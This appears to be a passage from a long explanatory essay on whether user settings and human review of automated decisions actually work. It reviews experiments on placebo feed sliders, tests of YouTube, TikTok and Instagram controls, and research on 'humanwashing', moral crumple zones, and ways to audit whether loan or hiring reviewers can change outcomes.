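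The follow-ups also suggest that low use of the slider does not explain the small effect. About 63% of people used the slider they were offered, compared with 32% who used the working slider in the main experiment, but the average gain did not grow. Even if only that 32% benefited in the main experiment, the overall average gain of 0.13 points would mean an average of about 0.4 points among them (0.13 / 0.32), less than half the 2018 figure.

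One remaining difference is that the 2018 feed showed only ten posts at a time, so moving the slider, even a random one, brought up new posts to read. In 2025 people could get more posts by scrolling. If this explains the gap, much of the original "placebo effect" was a real benefit of the slider, even though it did not work as labeled. Hsu's team suggests this as a possible explanation but did not test it.

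The claim that a fake slider makes a feed much more satisfying is therefore weak, and the 1-point figure isn't a reliable guide to what a dead setting will do for a product. But the new results don't suggest that people can recognise a dead setting, since those who used the random slider felt about as much in control as those who used the working one. Hsu's team didn't retest whether users blame themselves, and all these findings come from a minute of browsing. Over months, users might lose faith in a dead slider, as people did with the dead keys in the noise and shock experiment, or they might get used to it and never check whether it works.

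### How to test a setting

These experiments suggest a procedure that a company, an auditor or a patient user can follow. The tester first writes down what the setting should change, in which direction and by how much. For a popularity slider, posts at the top position should have more likes than those at the bottom. For a "not interested" button, the share of similar videos should fall over, say, the next 200. Without a stated direction, a slider that only shuffles posts would pass the test, because it changes the feed.

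The tester then compares the system's output with the setting on and off, keeping everything else the same. This doesn't require users' opinions and can often be done without users. Suppose the lender's software gives its two reviewers a "caution" slider with five positions, and higher caution should make the system recommend rejecting more of the doubtful applicants. The lender can run last week's 1,000 applications again at each position. If the system recommends rejecting the same 300 people every time, the slider has no effect on its recommendations. If it recommends rejecting 300 people at every position but not the same 300, the slider changes which applicants it recommends rejecting but not how many, and a tester who looked only at the totals would miss the change.

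Feeds and chatbots can give different results on two runs with identical settings, so the tester should first run the system several times without changing the settings to see how much the output varies. A setting has a measurable effect only if changing it alters the output by more than this normal variation.

Testers can also vary the strength of the setting. The number of rejections should keep rising as the slider moves from 1 to 5, and pressing a feedback button on ten videos should have more effect than pressing it on one. A setting may work only at its extremes, or reach its full effect at the first step. The forecasting experiments showed that users' reactions won't reveal this.

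To find out how the setting affects *users*, the tester needs a working version, a sham version that looks the same, and a version with no setting, with people assigned to them at random. If *S* is average satisfaction in each group, then

*S*(working) − *S*(none) = [*S*(working) − *S*(sham)] + [*S*(sham) − *S*(none)]

The first bracket is what the working mechanism adds, and the second is what people gain from a setting that only appears to work. A company that compares the working version only with no setting measures the sum of the two and may attribute all of it to the mechanism. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022) urge designers to also test a sham version, as medical researchers do. They found 27 relevant publications in a major computing library, and only four had done this.

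A sham setting can have side effects of its own, as the ten-post feed may have had. To account for this, Hsu's team showed one group a random feed with no slider. It also helps to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of what is chosen. When Hsu and Karahalios (2024) let people choose where an advertisement appeared in a video, the choice itself gave them little benefit apart from the placement they ended up with.

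Output and satisfaction need to be measured separately because either can change without the other. Kosch's team told people that an AI was adapting word puzzles to them when it wasn't. In the second of their two experiments, people then rated their own performance higher but made about as many errors as before. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, 2026) had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse. In two of three rounds, they falsely told the students that the mouse was supported by AI. The students expected to do better in those rounds but didn't, and afterwards they rated the mouse no easier to use. With so few people, the experiment could have missed a small effect, but it suggests that a false description can raise expectations without improving performance or making a tool seem easier to use.

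A label can also make people less satisfied. In *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?*, Klesel and Messer (2026) offered people a choice between two chatbot models, one with five stars for performance and a poor energy rating, the other with three stars and a good energy rating. Both were GPT-4o mini. The 68 people who chose the model labeled efficient gave it a median satisfaction score of 5.33, compared with 6.00 among the 105 who chose the one labeled stronger, although the two groups wrote about the same number of prompts. Participants chose their own group, so people who care about energy may just be harsher judges. Still, anyone who relied on the satisfaction scores would have concluded that the menu switched between a better and a worse model.

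### Testing YouTube's buttons

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, applied much of this design to a real platform. For Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate*, volunteers installed a browser extension that could add a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube videos. Mozilla randomly assigned them to six groups. In four groups, pressing the button sent YouTube a signal, which differed by group: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". The fifth group had a sham button that sent nothing, and the sixth had no extra button. According to Mozilla's *Quantitative study*, which describes the methods, the analysis covered 22,722 people between December 2021 and June 2022.

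Mozilla counted a recommendation as bad if it closely resembled a video the person had already rejected. Research assistants compared about 44,000 pairs of videos by hand, and a machine learning model trained on their judgments estimated the rest. In the sham group, about 2.3% of pairs were bad.

All four signals reduced the number of bad recommendations. Engadget gives the reductions as 43% for "don't recommend channel", 29% for removing a video from the watch history, 12% for "dislike" and 11% for "not interested". Applied to the 2.3% rate, they give a rough idea of what one user would see:

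| Signal sent after rejecting a video | Similar videos among the next 1,000 recommended |
|---|---|
| None (sham button) | 23 |
| "Not interested" | 20 |
| "Dislike" | 20 |
| Remove from watch history | 16 |
| "Don't recommend channel" | 13 |

An ordinary user could not notice a fall from 23 to 20, because chance alone would typically move the count by about five if each recommendation were independent. Understandably, many of the more than 2,700 people Mozilla surveyed felt that YouTube's buttons did nothing. Mozilla's *Does this button work?* says "They're right", which goes further than the data. The buttons had a real but weak effect, and the strongest stopped nearly half of the unwanted videos.

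Whether that makes them nominal depends on what users are led to expect from them. Mozilla accepts that one press of "not interested" need not remove a whole topic. "Don't recommend channel" is a clearer instruction, so its failures are easier to judge. Videos from the rejected channel made up about 0.4% of later recommendations in the sham group and about 0.1% in the group that used this button. The button removed about three quarters of them, though a user might reasonably expect it to remove them all. Some people may have gone back to the channel themselves, but Mozilla doubts that this explains every case.

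Whether people can find a control also matters. Among participants who gave feedback at most 50 times, those with the extra one-click button gave it 50 times per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 23 times for those with only YouTube's own menus.

### Newer tests of TikTok and Instagram

YouTube may have changed since 2022, and a more recent test of TikTok had a stronger result. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) created test accounts, got TikTok to show each account many videos on one topic, then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts. The copies started with equally personalised feeds, so the researchers could try different actions on them and see what each action did.

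In a first test, accounts that kept watching cooking videos got a feed that was 30.5% cooking. The share was 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked each one "Not Interested", about the same as for accounts with no history. The button worked, though TikTok hides it in the "Share" menu or behind a long press on the video.

The TikTok accounts marked every cooking video they saw, while the YouTube volunteers who rejected any videos rejected about five each over the whole study. This difference in how often they pressed the button may partly explain the gap between the two results. The studies also differ in platform, year and definition of an unwanted video, so they can't establish which company's button is better.

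Kaplan's team then had some accounts stop signalling disinterest and start watching the topic again, in 15 runs covering cooking, fitness and sports betting. The topic came back significantly in 5 of the 15 runs after "Not Interested" and in 11 after skipping alone. A user may want cooking videos to return when they start watching them again, but someone trying to give up betting might want the button to keep working even after a lapse. The team also points out that a statistically significant change can still be much smaller than users expect, so their result doesn't contradict people who say the button failed them.

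An audit of Instagram's safety tools for teenagers was much less favourable. Fairplay's *Instagram Teen Accounts fail to protect children, safety tools testing reveals* (2025) reports that 64% of the tools tested were ineffective and only 17% worked as Meta, Instagram's owner, described. Arturo Béjar, a Meta whistleblower, tried 47 of the 53 listed tools on test accounts, and Fairplay says university researchers verified his results. A Meta spokesperson replied in the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk* that the audit misstated how the tools work.

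Fairplay campaigns for stricter laws, and rating each tool red, yellow or green takes more judgment than counting videos. But comparing each tool with the company's own description of it is a sound method, and Meta could respond by publishing its own tests.

### Is a placebo control ever acceptable?

Some designers defend settings that do nothing. In *Benevolent Deception in Human Computer Interaction*, Adar, Tan and Teevan (2013) use "benevolent deception" to mean deception intended to benefit the user as well as the developer. They argue that researchers have focused on eliminating malicious deception and ignored cases in which deception helps. The usual example is a pedestrian crossing button that does nothing. It barely harms pedestrians, and it may make the wait easier to bear.

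Doctors have argued about the same question for longer. In *Ravines and Sugar Pills*, Pugh defends some deceptive placebo prescriptions, arguing that they can involve a different kind of deception from others. Hsu and colleagues cite a 2013 survey in which 76% of people found a placebo acceptable if the doctor was certain it would help, while about 21% said a placebo was never acceptable. The American Medical Association forbids doctors to give placebos without the patient's informed consent. Patients can benefit from a placebo even when they know it is one, which weakens the case for lying to them.

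The comparison with medicine mostly counts against placebo settings. A sugar pill may give a patient the pain relief they want, but a popularity slider that selects posts at random can't provide the popular posts its user wants, however pleasant it feels to use. Hsu's team thinks such controls are rarely ethical in social media, because people use feeds for many reasons and many use them for news. A random selection presented as popular can mislead people about what most others are reading.

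They do allow for exceptions. A platform might ignore a request for more dieting videos from a user with an eating disorder, or tell someone who has spent hours on distressing posts that there is nothing new to see. They justify this on the grounds that the user would approve if asked. That is a reasonable test, but a platform that only guesses the answer is likely to guess in its own favour. It could instead ask users by letting them turn on such limits in advance.

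The benefit now looks small as well. A random slider seems to add about a tenth of a point of satisfaction or less, rather than the full point that designers could once cite as a benefit to users. Such a small gain is a poor excuse for deceiving them, especially if those who find out stop trusting the settings that work.

A setting that doesn't do what it says also carries legal risk. According to Hsu and colleagues, American regulators treat a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices, and EU rules prohibit practices that materially impair people's ability to make free and informed decisions. Facebook once offered a "Friends Only" setting but still shared the data with outside apps that those friends used. A lawsuit and a $5 billion settlement followed.

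Researchers who test a setting against a sham also deceive people, at least for a while. Around 2014, the dating site OkCupid drew ethical objections for showing some users falsely high compatibility scores without their informed consent. A company can test its settings without secretly giving customers broken ones. Mozilla's volunteers had opted in to the experiment, and the TikTok team used its own accounts.

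A placebo is easiest to defend when the person wants only the feeling of control and nothing else depends on it, and hardest when the control is supposed to be a safeguard. A parent who believes that a safety tool is filtering a child's messages has less reason to look at them, so a tool that does nothing can leave the child worse off than having no tool. For settings that only partly work, Mozilla proposes that YouTube explain next to the button what the button will and won't do, for example that blocking a channel may still let through similar videos from other channels.

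## How a human reviewer reassures the public, and who is blamed for failures

The lender's applicants cannot adjust any settings and only receive a letter saying that a staff member confirms every decision. Researchers have tested whether such statements reassure people by describing decision processes to them and varying the human role.

### Does the assurance work?

In a 2021 paper, Naomi Aoki reported an online experiment on AI in public services, in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they were told that a human was in the loop. This initial trust rests on the statement alone, since people have not yet seen the system or its reviewers at work.

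*Ties of Trust* (2025) reports a similar result for a tool that uses a large language model to analyse political speeches. Participants thought the tool's results were more accurate when humans checked them. Telling one group that the checkers were data journalists did not raise its ratings, and checks by "humans" were rated slightly higher than checks by "experts". One participant remarked that people cannot judge fully objectively. Participants may have distrusted journalists on politics, but the result suggests that naming a better-qualified reviewer doesn't always reassure people more.

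Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, tested whether people distinguish strong review from weak review. They recruited 1,598 Americans through Mechanical Turk and asked each to read about three government decisions: where to expect violent crime, which students to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees. Each participant read about only one of four arrangements and rated its fairness and accuracy on 7-point scales, without learning how any case turned out.

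| Arrangement | Fairness | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Computer analyses the case, and a human always analyses it too before deciding | 5.20 | 5.20 |
| Human analyses the case and decides alone | 4.89 | 4.90 |
| Computer analyses the case, and the human who decides usually relies on that alone | 4.84 | 5.01 |
| Computer analyses the case and decides, and no human can override it | 4.64 | 4.83 |

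People rated thorough review 0.36 points fairer than weak review, and weak review 0.20 points fairer than the computer alone. These differences are small, about 0.23 and 0.13 standard deviations if ratings vary as much as the researchers assume in their power calculations. Even the computer alone scored above the midpoint of the scale.

Thorough review raised fairness ratings from 4.64 for the computer alone to 5.20, a gain of 0.56 points. Weak review raised them by 0.20 points, or 36% as much. An organisation could therefore openly admit that its staff usually follow the computer and still get about a third of the gain from thorough review.

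Participants could tell the difference because the descriptions explained it. The lender's letter does not explain it, so an applicant who reads that a member of staff confirms every decision may well picture someone analysing the whole file. However, no group in this experiment read such a vague description.

In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) found no evidence that human oversight made a bank's loan decisions seem fairer. They asked 267 people to judge how the bank had rejected a fictional customer's application. In some versions the process was fully automatic, while in others a bank employee checked the cases in which the algorithm had low confidence. Giving the customer a way to contest the decision did make the process seem fairer. In exploratory analyses, human oversight seemed to make people think the process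 was less consistent and more open to bias.

The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Yurrita and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of about half a standard deviation, and the benefit of weak review in the larger experiment was about a quarter that size. Their participants also knew that the bank had turned Kim down, which may have made an employee's involvement less reassuring.

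Some people find a machine fairer than a human. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach describe a survey in which students thought an algorithm would make fairer and less biased university admissions decisions than a human committee. In an experiment they cite, Black participants preferred red-light cameras to a police officer after seeing a picture that suggested the local force employed too few Black officers. Who the human is seems to matter a good deal. Yurrita (2025) varied the decision-maker's profile, the type of model and the source of its data in an experiment with 223 people. Only the profile affected how able and well-meaning the decision-maker seemed.

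### What people wanted after ChatGPT

Most of these experiments measure reactions to a single description. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, instead asked what arrangement people would choose. They surveyed 1,514 Swiss adults in early 2022 and another 1,488 in mid-2023, before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Both groups considered seven kinds of decision, including loans, hiring, medical diagnosis and the release of prisoners. These are the average shares across all seven:

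| Preferred arrangement | Early 2022 | Mid-2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 8% | 7% |
| AI decides, and a human always checks and intervenes if necessary | 30% | 26% |
| Human decides with advice from AI | 42% | 41% |
| Human decides without AI | 18% | 26% |

Demand for human control rose only because a larger share of people wanted no AI at all. Support fell for having a human check the AI's decisions, the option closest to what the lender does. An organisation that adds a sign-off step because "the public wants human oversight" may be offering something that fewer people now want. Still, about two thirds of the answers in 2023 favoured some combination of human and AI.

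Opinions about loans moved in the same direction. On a scale from 1 for AI alone to 4 for a human alone, the average rose from 2.55 to 2.81. The survey cannot prove that ChatGPT caused the change, because much else happened between the two waves and different people answered each time. Opinions may have changed again since 2023, as AI has continued to advance.

### False security and "humanwashing"

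Politicians have good reason to promise human review if it reassures voters. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes human review as the safeguard American policymakers now choose by default and calls its logic "politically reassuring".

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green thinks this reassurance does harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green argues that such policies are based on an unsupported assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. If they can't, requiring oversight makes a flawed algorithm easier to adopt without fixing it, because officials can answer objections by pointing to the person who has the final say. The policy then creates a false sense of security, and the agency and the software vendor can blame that person when something goes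 wrong.

In one of Green's examples, *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, on the understanding that judges would still use their own discretion. In another, Detroit police arrested an innocent man after face recognition software produced a false match, and the police chief blamed sloppy detective work.

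This argument depends partly on how well reviewers perform, which researchers can measure, and partly on what an agency would have done without the promise of review. If the agency would have dropped or fixed the algorithm, the promise did harm by letting a flawed system through. If it would have used the algorithm anyway, a weak review wastes money but may not make decisions any worse. Green's cases show how a promise of review can excuse a flawed system, but they don't show how often this happens.

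Suppose the lender's board will accept no more than 20 wrong decisions a week, and the system makes 50. The board should refuse to use the system without reviewers. With reviewers, it should agree only if they catch at least 30 of the 50 errors (60%) and don't reverse any correct recommendations. If the board approves the system because "a person confirms every decision", without asking what share of errors the reviewers catch, it may be accepting all 50.

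Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop" itself. They compare its use to greenwashing, in which companies make their products sound better for the environment than they are. Humanwashing makes an AI system look as good as possible by mentioning a human, without disclosing what that human does or whether their involvement helps.

Wilson and colleagues trace part of the problem to the metaphor of a human "in the loop". A remotely operated robot has a real loop, in which sensors send information to a controller, the controller sends instructions to the motors, and a human can sit between the two. But when a friend promises to keep someone "in the loop", that person expects to hear the news and usually needn't act on it. They argue that the phrase blurs the difference between controlling something and merely knowing about it. They add that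 most AI decision systems contain no loop at all, because the decision doesn't routinely flow back to where the information came from.

Their point about loops is weaker than their practical advice. Plenty of useful terms began as loose metaphors, and a lender does eventually find out which borrowers repaid. They advise anyone who comes across the phrase to ask whether the human helps to train the system or takes part in its decisions. If the human takes part in decisions, the reader should also ask what effect the human is supposed to have and what evidence there is for it. They identify a risk but do not measure how often organisations fail this test.

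### What a visible human may be worth

Defenders of human review can reply that it has purposes besides catching errors. Someone about to lose a job or be refused a home loan may want a hearing, or at least not want a machine to handle the case as a row of data. They may also want somebody to answer for the decision. None of this requires the reviewer to be more accurate than the system.

There is some evidence that people object to leaving decisions to a computer for reasons other than expected mistakes. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach found that participants rated the computer alone as less fair, even though they expected it to be about as accurate as a human working alone. Allowing for expected accuracy hardly changed how much they disliked it, though it did explain much of their preference for thorough joint review over a human alone. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018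 experiment by Lee in which people judged algorithms and human managers about equally fair at tasks such as scheduling. They considered the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating workers, partly because they found it dehumanising to be evaluated by a machine.

People may also prefer a human reviewer because they hope to change that person's mind. *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* (Lyons, Miller and Velloso, 2023) suggests that people see human reviewers as easier to influence than algorithms, and so as giving them more control over the result. In the paper's online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. This desire for control connects the reassured public with the forecasters and slider users in the earlier experiments.

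These are good reasons to involve a person, but they don't justify every kind of involvement. An employee who never contacts an applicant gives them no hearing, and one who approves a file unread treats the applicant with no more dignity than the software does. Ji (2026) observes in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on oversight usually focuses on the operator, but should also examine whether the person being judged can understand and question the decision. Participants in the loan experiment likewise valued Kim's chance to contest the rejection but not the employee's check. The lender might do more for its applicants if its reviewers spent some of their 40 hours talking to people it has rejected.

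### The moral crumple zone

Making someone answerable for a decision also exposes that person to blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses that term for a person who is blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation because the blame falls on the human.

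Elish's first example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators had to infer the water level from another tank, which stayed full, so they thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with clogged filters. Within two weeks, the Los Angeles Times ran a front-page headline blaming the accident mainly on "human error".

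The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 killed all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. American news reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew that these sensors could freeze and had begun replacing them, but had not yet done so on this plane. Elish accepts that the pilots had enough information to recover, but they had spent most of their careers monitoring automation and had little practice at taking over in an emergency.

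In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking down. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's system had switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time. Before investigators published these findings, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

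Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave six patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public heard about these accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced them to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not see that the machine had malfunctioned. People seem most likely to blame an operator when the accident is sudden and public and the operator appears to have had a chance to prevent it.

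Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, and the operators in them made mistakes, so the cases can't show that people generally blame humans too much. Experiments can test this by holding the facts constant. In a 2020 experiment by Edmond Awad and colleagues, participants read about hypothetical crashes in which two drivers shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian, and then divided the blame. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human.

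People didn't blame a human for a mistake that only the machine had made, which is partly good news for operators. But a reviewer who misses an error is in a worse position, because both the system and the reviewer have then made a mistake. If people judge loan decisions as they judge car crashes, which this experiment did not test, they will tend to place little blame on the system. Reviewers might even blame themselves, as users of the random slider often did when their feed was poor.

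Elish does not object to holding humans responsible. Machines cannot answer to society as people can, so it is reasonable to look for a person. But "human error" usually means the operator's error, not an error by the people who designed the system or set the working conditions. When a customer of the lender complains about a wrongful rejection, the record will show which reviewer pressed "confirm", but probably not who decided that 2.4 minutes per application was enough. If the lender dismisses the reviewer, the replacement will have the same 2.4 minutes, and the system will still make 50 mistakes a week.

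## Checking whether the reviewer can change the decision

Before measuring how many errors a reviewer catches, an auditor would do well to check whether the reviewer can catch any. The auditor can do this without knowing which decisions were wrong, mostly from records the organisation already keeps. The reviewer has to act on every case before the decision takes effect, and be free to disagree with the system. The reviewer also needs evidence beyond the system's score, and the skill and time to weigh it. If any of this is missing, the control is nominal for at least some of the people affected.

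Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses similar criteria. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), tells organisations to apply them every time they make a decision about a person and to record what the human did.

Without such a record, an auditor can rely only on the organisation's own account, and most organisations rate their own oversight favourably. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that have adopted AI say they check its output, and only 2% report no oversight at all. The ICO's work with employers, described below, is a reason to doubt such answers.

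### Does review come first?

To check whether the reviewer acts in time to change the decision, the lender can compare when the reviewer confirmed or overrode each recommendation with when the system sent the letter or released the money. The reviewer's timestamp should always be earlier. A process diagram is weaker evidence, because the software may send decisions automatically if nobody acts by a deadline. A second letter correcting the first is another warning sign, because it means the reviewer changed the decision only after the applicant had heard it.

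Some organisations count appeals as human review. In an example from the ICO, a bank's system decides whether to offer customers a higher credit limit, and a person looks at a case only if the customer challenges the result. The ICO says this process has no meaningful human involvement.

Appeals can correct mistakes, but only for people who appeal. PBS reports that American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. If the lender's system rejected 300 applicants a week and they appealed at the same rate, the reviewers would see fewer than one case a week.

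People can also be involved too early. In the ICO's view, designing the system doesn't count as reviewing its decisions, because the designers finish long before the system assesses any particular person. Typing in the data doesn't count either.

### Does it cover every case?

To check coverage, the auditor compares the number of decisions the organisation issued with the number of review records, separately for each stage of the process and for approvals and rejections. The totals won't match if the system filters out some applications before they reach the reviewers. Matching totals don't prove that anyone reviewed the cases, because the software may create a review record even if nobody has opened the file. Dozens of confirmations in the same second suggest that someone selected a whole page of cases and confirmed them with one click.

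Spot checks don't pass this test, because no one reviews the decisions that aren't selected. They are still a sensible way to estimate how often a system is wrong.

### Red, amber and green candidates

For *Recruitment rewired*, published in March 2026, the ICO examined coverage in recruitment by gathering evidence from more than 30 employers that volunteered to talk to it. The employers' tools scored candidates on, for example, written answers, video interviews and behavioural games. Most of the employers believed these tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose by hand who went through to the next stage.

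The ICO explains in the chapter *Meaningful human involvement* that the evidence indicated the employers were, in practice, making solely automated decisions. Managers with many applications were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates, and in some cases did nothing before the system's result took effect.

One case study describes a tool that rates each candidate green, amber or red. The manager can read every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice the manager concentrates on the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. The same manager using the same tool can therefore give some candidates a real review and others only a nominal one.

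Most checks on paper would miss this problem, because the manager acts before the rejection goes out, has the authority to decide otherwise, has the answers available and has completed the training. If an auditor asked about a recent hire, the manager could truthfully describe a careful review. The auditor would find the problem only by splitting the log by colour and comparing how many files the manager opened in each group, and for how long.

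The manager's behaviour is easy to understand. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. Spending five minutes on each would take 833 hours, or about 21 weeks of full-time work. The employer needs 100 good people and will probably find them among the green candidates. If it wrongly rejects someone, it never finds out. The ICO saw the tension between efficiency and human review most clearly in rejections, the decisions candidates have most reason to care about. In a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and HR professionals by Zinc, a company that sells background checks, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

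The lender's reviewers have a similar incentive. A bad loan eventually shows up as missed payments, but nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Suppose the reviewers spend all their time on the 700 recommended approvals and confirm the 300 recommended rejections without reviewing them. They then have 3.4 minutes for each approval instead of 2.4, but if 25 of the week's 50 errors are wrongful rejections, they will miss all 25.

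The ICO contrasts the red, amber and green case with a recruiter who goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, can also consult CVs, and then decides whether each person progresses. This counts as meaningful involvement. Employers can instead accept that they are making automated decisions and give candidates the safeguards the law requires.

These findings don't show how common the problem is in Britain, because the ICO spoke to volunteers rather than conducting an audit, and it doesn't say how many of the employers fell short. It also didn't look at whether candidates suffered harm. Employers with something to hide seem less likely to volunteer, though, so the sample probably doesn't exaggerate the problem. According to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026), 16 companies had acted on the ICO's recommendations by the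 time it published the report. Data protection authorities elsewhere in Europe will also look at automated recruitment decisions, which the European Data Protection Board has chosen for its coordinated enforcement in 2027, according to Privacy Track's *Automated Recruitment*.

### Can the reviewer disagree without penalty?

A written procedure will usually establish whether reviewers are allowed to override the system, but not whether they can do so safely. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019) summarises earlier ICO advice that reviewers should be confident they won't be penalised for overriding. The ICO also wanted organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its output. The second condition matters because a careful reviewer will also agree most of the time if the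 system is usually right.

The relevant documents are those that set out the rules for bonuses and performance targets and the steps the software requires. Suppose one of the lender's reviewers can confirm a recommendation with a click, but overriding one takes six extra minutes because the software requires a written explanation and a manager's signature. The reviewer could handle two and a half other applications in that time, so a weekly target gives them a reason not to override.

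The auditor should also interview reviewers in private and ask when they last overrode the system and what happened next. If they all say they are free to disagree but none can remember doing so, they may not be free to in practice. The auditor can also check the log for how often managers reversed overrides, and whether reviewers made fewer of them after a colleague got into trouble for one.

*Crediting Humans* (Züger, Mahlow and colleagues, 2025) examines these pressures in German consumer lending. It draws on a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The banks' systems give each application a green, yellow or red light. Staff should generally approve green applications and reject red ones. Yellow means the system has no clear recommendation, so the case goes to a risk analyst, who considers additional criteria and can decide largely independently.

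The researchers found that incentives and fear of consequences can affect how people use this freedom. An employee whose bonus depends on accurate forecasts may be more cautious than one whose bonus depends on the volume of loans. Staff who expect serious consequences for a wrong decision may be less willing to depart from the recommendation. This seems plausible, since a failed override stands out in the records more than a wrong confirmation does. But the study relied on interviews and did not measure how often fear stopped anyone from overriding.

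### Does the reviewer see more than the score?

A reviewer who sees only a score and a cut-off can check only whether the score is above the cut-off, which the software has already done. The auditor should therefore list what is on the reviewer's screen and use the access log to find out which documents the reviewer opens.

Scores can be unreliable in ways that a reviewer cannot see. The campaign group Privacy International tested two AI recruitment platforms for *Humanless Resources?*, published in July 2026. It found that the same algorithm scored identical CVs differently on different attempts, with little or no explanation of how it reached the numbers. A manager who saw one score would not know that a second attempt might have produced a different one. Generic CVs written by AI also scored higher than CVs written by people, even though the AI versions left out obvious information. A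 manager could notice the missing information only by reading the CV.

The German interviews include cases in which extra information changed the assessment of a customer. One adviser described a man who had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment was enough to support him until then, but the system treated him as having no income. At another bank, an employee arranged a home loan by hand for parents on parental leave. A banking expert complained that online application forms have no free text field, so customers cannot explain circumstances like these.

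If the lender's reviewers see only the data the system used, they will have no reason to question the rejection of someone like the man with the severance payment. Their case notes may show this problem if they merely repeat the recommendation, as in "declined, score 54". In an interview, the auditor can ask a reviewer to explain a past decision without mentioning the score. A reviewer who cannot do this probably used no other evidence.

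### Does the reviewer have the skill?

The ICO expects reviewers to understand the system's logic, output, limitations and risks. Organisations usually offer training records as proof, but these show only that someone attended a course. It is more informative to ask reviewers what the system leaves out and where it tends to go wrong.

Züger and colleagues found that even people who worked closely with credit systems often misunderstood them. Staff called their system AI, but managers explained that it followed fairly simple rules and used no machine learning. Some people directly involved in lending greatly overestimated what the technology could do. An employee who believes the system has learned from thousands of earlier loans may trust it to recognise an unusual case, such as a severance payment, even though it has no rule for one. Reviewers who understand the system at first may also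 lose skill as they rely on it.

### Does the reviewer have the time?

This check needs only a simple calculation. If the reviewers have *H* hours between them and a proper review takes *m* minutes, they can review

*n* = 60*H* / *m*

cases. To estimate *m*, the auditor can time experienced reviewers while they read complete files and write down a reason for each decision. Suppose this takes 12 minutes at the lender. Forty hours are then enough for 60 × 40 / 12 = 200 applications, and the other 800 get no proper review. The table gives the results for other review times.

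| Minutes per proper review | Applications reviewed in 40 hours | Errors among them, if picked at random | Hours needed for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 1,000 | 50 | 40 |
| 5 | 480 | 24 | 83 |
| 12 | 200 | 10 | 200 |
| 20 | 120 | 6 | 333 |

At 12 minutes per case, reviewers who never made a mistake would catch about 10 of the 50 errors, or 20%, if they picked their cases at random. More talent or motivation could not raise that rate much. To review every case properly, the lender would need ten reviewers working the same hours instead of two.

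The lender could also choose the 200 cases so that they contain more of the errors. The board would accept no more than 20 wrong decisions a week, so reviewers had to catch at least 30 errors. Those 30 would have to be among the 200 cases, giving them an error rate of at least 15%, compared with 5% overall. A yellow light like the German banks' might achieve this if the system's confidence tends to be low when it is wrong, but it would not help with errors made with high confidence. The lender would also have to stop telling applicants that a member of staff confirms every decision, or at least admit that for most of them this means a click.

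The auditor should check how long reviewers spend on each case, not just the average. An average of 2.4 minutes could mean that the reviewers skimmed all 1,000 files, or that they spent 12 minutes on each of 200 and almost none on the rest. Short times are also better evidence of a poor review than long times are of a careful one. Nobody can properly review a loan application in three seconds, but a file that stayed open for ten minutes may have been left unattended.

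### Cigna's bulk denials

A case at Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, shows how little time a formal human review can take. ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's PxDx system checked whether the diagnosis on a claim was one for which the company considered the test or procedure acceptable. If it wasn't, the system flagged the claim for denial, and a company doctor, called a medical director, signed off on the denial.

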